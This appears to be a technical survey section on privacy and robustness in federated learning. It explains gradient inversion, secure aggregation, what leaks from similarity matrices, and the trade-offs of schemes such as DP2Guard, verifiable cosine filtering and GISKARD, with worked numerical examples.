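Gradients can reveal exact training examples if a network's first layer consists of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, and each unit is connected to the whole input. If only one example $x$ in a batch activates a unit, the gradient for the unit's weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is the number $c$, so dividing the first by the second gives $x$. For instance, weight gradients of (−0.1, −0.45) and a bias gradient of −0.5 give the input (0.2, 0.9).

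In a large batch, most units respond to several examples, which limited earlier versions of this attack. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets around this by subtraction. Once the attacker has one example and its label, it can compute that example's gradient and remove it from the total. Some units that had responded to two examples now have a contribution from only one, and the attacker repeats the step. From a single gradient, an observer who did not tamper with the model recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. The attack needs a one-step gradient and a first layer of this kind, so it doesn't apply directly to FedAvg's pseudo-gradients.

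### Secure aggregation

The usual protection is secure aggregation, which *CQSA* (2026) defines as a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates while keeping each one hidden. For example, every pair of clients can agree on a random vector that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update then looks like noise, but the random vectors cancel in the sum.

Showing the server only the sum of the updates also hides malicious clients. Suppose two updates sum to (7, 7). They could be (3, 4) and (4, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.96, or (47, 47) and (−40, −40), with a cosine similarity of −1. The server receives the same sum in both cases. Plain averaging needs only that sum, but Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLTrust cannot run without the individual updates.

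A compromise is to reveal the comparisons but not the updates. Sattler and colleagues suggest that all clients apply the same secret rotation to their updates, or shuffle the entries in the same secret order. Neither operation changes the updates' lengths or the angles between them, so the server can still compute every cosine. The server averages the transformed updates, and the clients reverse the transformation. However, if a single client gives the server the secret, the server can recover every client's update.

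Newer designs achieve a similar result with cryptography. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), the clients jointly compute the distance between every pair of hidden updates, and the coordinator learns these distances. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), one server sees the distances multiplied by a common factor, which preserves their order.

### What the similarities reveal

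The cosines for all pairs of clients form a similarity matrix. Because similar data produces similar updates, anyone who sees this matrix can tell which clients probably hold similar data. In an experiment from *Adversarial Predictions of Data Distributions Across Federated Internet-of-Things Devices* (2023), 100 clients trained from the same starting model, and their models clustered by the most common label in each client's data. A coordinator who knows that one hospital specialises in cancer could use the matrix to guess which others do too.

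A coordinator that secretly runs some of the clients can learn much more. If one of them sends an update that is 1 for a single parameter and 0 elsewhere, its cosine with an honest update is the honest update's value for that parameter divided by the honest update's length. Ten such clients, one for each class bias of a digit classifier, reveal an honest client's ten bias gradients up to a common factor. Early in training, these gradients show whether the client holds only images of the digit 1. The aggregation rule may reject the fake clients, but by then the coordinator has seen their cosines.

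### The cost of comparing every pair

As with Krum, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients $n$. Each cosine takes about one multiplication for each of the model's $d$ weights, so the work grows as $n^2d$. For a model with a million weights, 100 clients require about 5 billion multiplications and 1,000 clients about 500 billion. This is manageable with unencrypted numbers, but multiplying encrypted numbers is far slower.

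Communication can also become a problem, because each client in the private distance protocol above sends a result for every pair of clients. With 10,000 clients, that is about 50 million numbers per client, about 50 times as many as in the update for a model with a million weights.

One remedy is to reduce $d$. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) compares short projections of the updates and bounds the resulting error in the cosine. With an error parameter of 0.1, two near-copies with a true cosine of 0.98 score at least 0.80 with high probability, but two honest clients with small batches and a true cosine of 0.09 could score about −0.01. Projections are therefore better for detecting copies than for detecting weak agreement. Another remedy is to compare each client with a single reference, which takes only $n$ comparisons.

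### DP2Guard: splitting each update between two servers

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Guard*, keep all the pairwise comparisons but avoid encryption by using two servers:

1. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one to each server.
2. Each server computes the average of the parts it received and subtracts it from every part.
3. The first server sends its results to the second, which adds the matching parts. The randomness cancels, leaving each client's update minus the average update.
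4. The second server computes each client's median cosine with the other clients. It also computes a spectral score, which measures how far the client's update lies along the direction in which the updates vary most.
5. It sorts the clients into two groups by these two scores. If the groups are clearly separate, it treats the smaller one as malicious.
6. It converts the scores into trust weights that also depend on earlier rounds. The servers then compute the weighted average of the updates and publish it, along with the weights, on a blockchain.

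Han and colleagues state that neither server alone learns anything about an individual update, provided the two do not collude. However, the published steps allow the second server to recover every update. After step 3 it lacks only the average update $\bar g$. Since the trust weights $\tau_i$ add up to 1, the published result is

$$\sum_i \tau_i g_i = \bar g + \sum_i \tau_i\,(g_i-\bar g),$$

and the second server knows everything here except $\bar g$.

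Suppose three clients send (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−1, 2). Their average is (2, 3), and the second server receives each update minus that average, which gives (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−3, −1). With trust weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the published result is (2.6, 3.2), and the weighted sum of what the server received is (0.6, 0.2). The difference between these is the average, (2, 3), and adding it to each vector the server received recovers all three updates.

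Han and colleagues' reconstruction attack produced recognisable images under plain averaging but only noise under DP2Guard. A second server that did this subtraction would have the same gradients as under plain averaging.

An earlier two-server scheme, ShieldFL, had a related flaw. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that it hid all the gradients behind the same random noise, which left the differences between them visible. A single malicious client could use its own gradient to work out the noise and then everyone else's gradients.

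Subtracting the average also changes what the cosine measures, because it removes the part of the gradient that all clients share. Among 50 honest clients with the same kind of data, the expected cosine is −1/49, or about −0.02, whatever the batch size, so a low score is normal for an honest client.

Each client in this scheme uploads two parts instead of one update, but total running time stayed close to that of plain averaging in tests with 50 to 200 clients. On CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients and skewed data (α = 0.5), the scheme's lowest accuracy over four attacks was 64.5%, compared with 60.7% for FLTrust and 24.3% for Multi-Krum. The design assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

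### Proving that the server applied the test

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) addresses the problem of a server that cheats by dropping updates or skipping the check. The server sees every update in full, while clients and outside auditors see only commitments and proofs. A commitment hides a value from everyone else and prevents the sender from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the committed values is true without revealing them.

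1. Each client scales its update to length 1 and publishes commitments to every entry and to the original length. It gives the server the means to open them.
2. The server adds up the scaled updates and computes each client's cosine with this sum.
3. It keeps the clients whose cosine reaches a threshold and averages their updates at their original lengths.
4. It publishes the result with proofs that it carried out steps 2 and 3 correctly on every valid submission.

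The proofs hide which clients the server rejected, and how many. This gives attackers less feedback, but an honest client can't find out that the server is discarding its work. Like any check on angles, the test needs a separate limit on length, because step 3 restores the original lengths.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested a fixed threshold on three datasets with 10–40% malicious clients. Over six attacks, accuracy was on average 2.7 points lower than with plain averaging and no attack. The coordinate-wise median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1, and both take much more computation to prove.

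For 100 clients and a million weights, creating the proofs would take an estimated 147 seconds and checking them 86 seconds. For 1,000 clients, the estimates rise to 30 minutes for creating the proofs and 14 minutes for checking them. In the prototype, which handled smaller cases, the proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes.

The scheme allows up to half the clients to be malicious and collude with one another. In its basic form, it also assumes that the server doesn't help a client pass off a wrongly scaled update. An optional proof from each client removes this assumption, but checking the proofs for 1,000 clients would take another 28 minutes.

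### A threshold at the average

A fixed threshold is difficult to choose because honest cosines change during training. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore offer an optional rule that rejects every client whose cosine is below the round's average. Like CosDefense's cut-off at the mean, this rule rejects someone in every round unless all the cosines are equal, even if everyone is honest. The table shows five clients in each row:

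| Situation | Cosines with the sum | Average | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 | 0.930 | 0.92 and 0.91 |
| All honest, closer together | 0.932, 0.931, 0.930, 0.929, 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.929 and 0.928 |
| All honest, one slightly higher | 0.95, 0.91, 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.918 | all four at 0.91 |
| One obvious attacker | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.10 | 0.768 | 0.10 |
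| One obvious and one subtle attacker | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.744 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the server excludes two of five honest clients. Making the clients ten times more alike, as in the second row, doesn't help because the threshold changes with them. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that this could exclude up to half of the honest clients, but in the third row it excludes four out of five.

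The rule works in the fourth row, where the attacker is far from everyone else. In the last row, the obvious attacker lowers the average enough for the subtle one, whose cosine is 0.80, to pass. Without the obvious attacker, the other four cosines would average 0.905 and the server would reject the subtle one.

Lesaignoux and colleagues also describe a test for whether the clients form two groups. Among other conditions, it requires the groups' average cosines to differ by at least 0.02, so it would keep every client in the second row. The reported accuracy results used neither this test nor the average threshold, so they do not measure the harm to honest groups.

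### Giskard: a median from counts

In *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), peers find the coordinate-wise median of their updates by counting, without a server and without comparing updates with one another. For each weight, the network announces a guess, and each peer privately answers 1 if its own value is at or below the guess and 0 otherwise. If a majority answer 1, the next guess is lower. If not, it is higher.

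Suppose five peers hold −3, 1, 2, 3 and 7, and the search covers −8 to 8:

| Guess | Peers at or below it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | higher |
| 4 | 4 | lower |
| 2 | 3 | lower |
| 1 | 2 | higher |

The median lies between 1 and 2, so the network returns 1.5, which is within 0.5 of the true median, 2. More guesses would bring the estimate closer.

Each peer splits its answers into random-looking pieces and gives one to each member of a small committee, so that a few members who combine their pieces learn nothing. The committee checks that every answer is 0 or 1, so a malicious peer can change a count by at most one. Committees pass their subtotals up a tree. The top committee adds random noise to the total for differential privacy and reveals the noisy total. Everyone learns the noisy counts, the guesses and the final median, but not any individual value or how similar two peers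 are.

The guarantee holds when fewer than a quarter of the peers are malicious, even if they collude freely, provided that the attacker chose which peers to corrupt before the protocol began.

Peers must exchange a very large amount of data. Touat and colleagues calculate that, with 10% malicious peers, finding the median of a single weight with ten guesses requires the busiest peer to send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. At 1 gigabit per second, transferring 392 GB takes about 52 minutes, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights. Even so, the busiest peer in a network of a million handles far less data than it would if one committee did all the work.

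Touat and colleagues measured accuracy by simulating the median without cryptography, with 25 attackers among 100 peers. Under an inner-product attack on MNIST, accuracy was 96% with moderately skewed data (α = 1) but only 18% with strongly skewed data (α = 0.1). On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, it was 21%. Hiding the updates does not protect the median from the effects of skewed data.

Adding the noise after counting works better than having each peer add noise to its own update, which makes honest updates vary more and so makes it easier for attackers to hide among them. In a test with 11,850 peers, 24% of them malicious, the median reached 63.1% under the inner-product attack with noise added to the counts, but 10% when each peer added noise for the same level of privacy.

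However, Giskard does not compare peers with each other, so it cannot detect that a peer has copied an update or that one party runs several peers. Each copy still counts as a separate vote on every weight.
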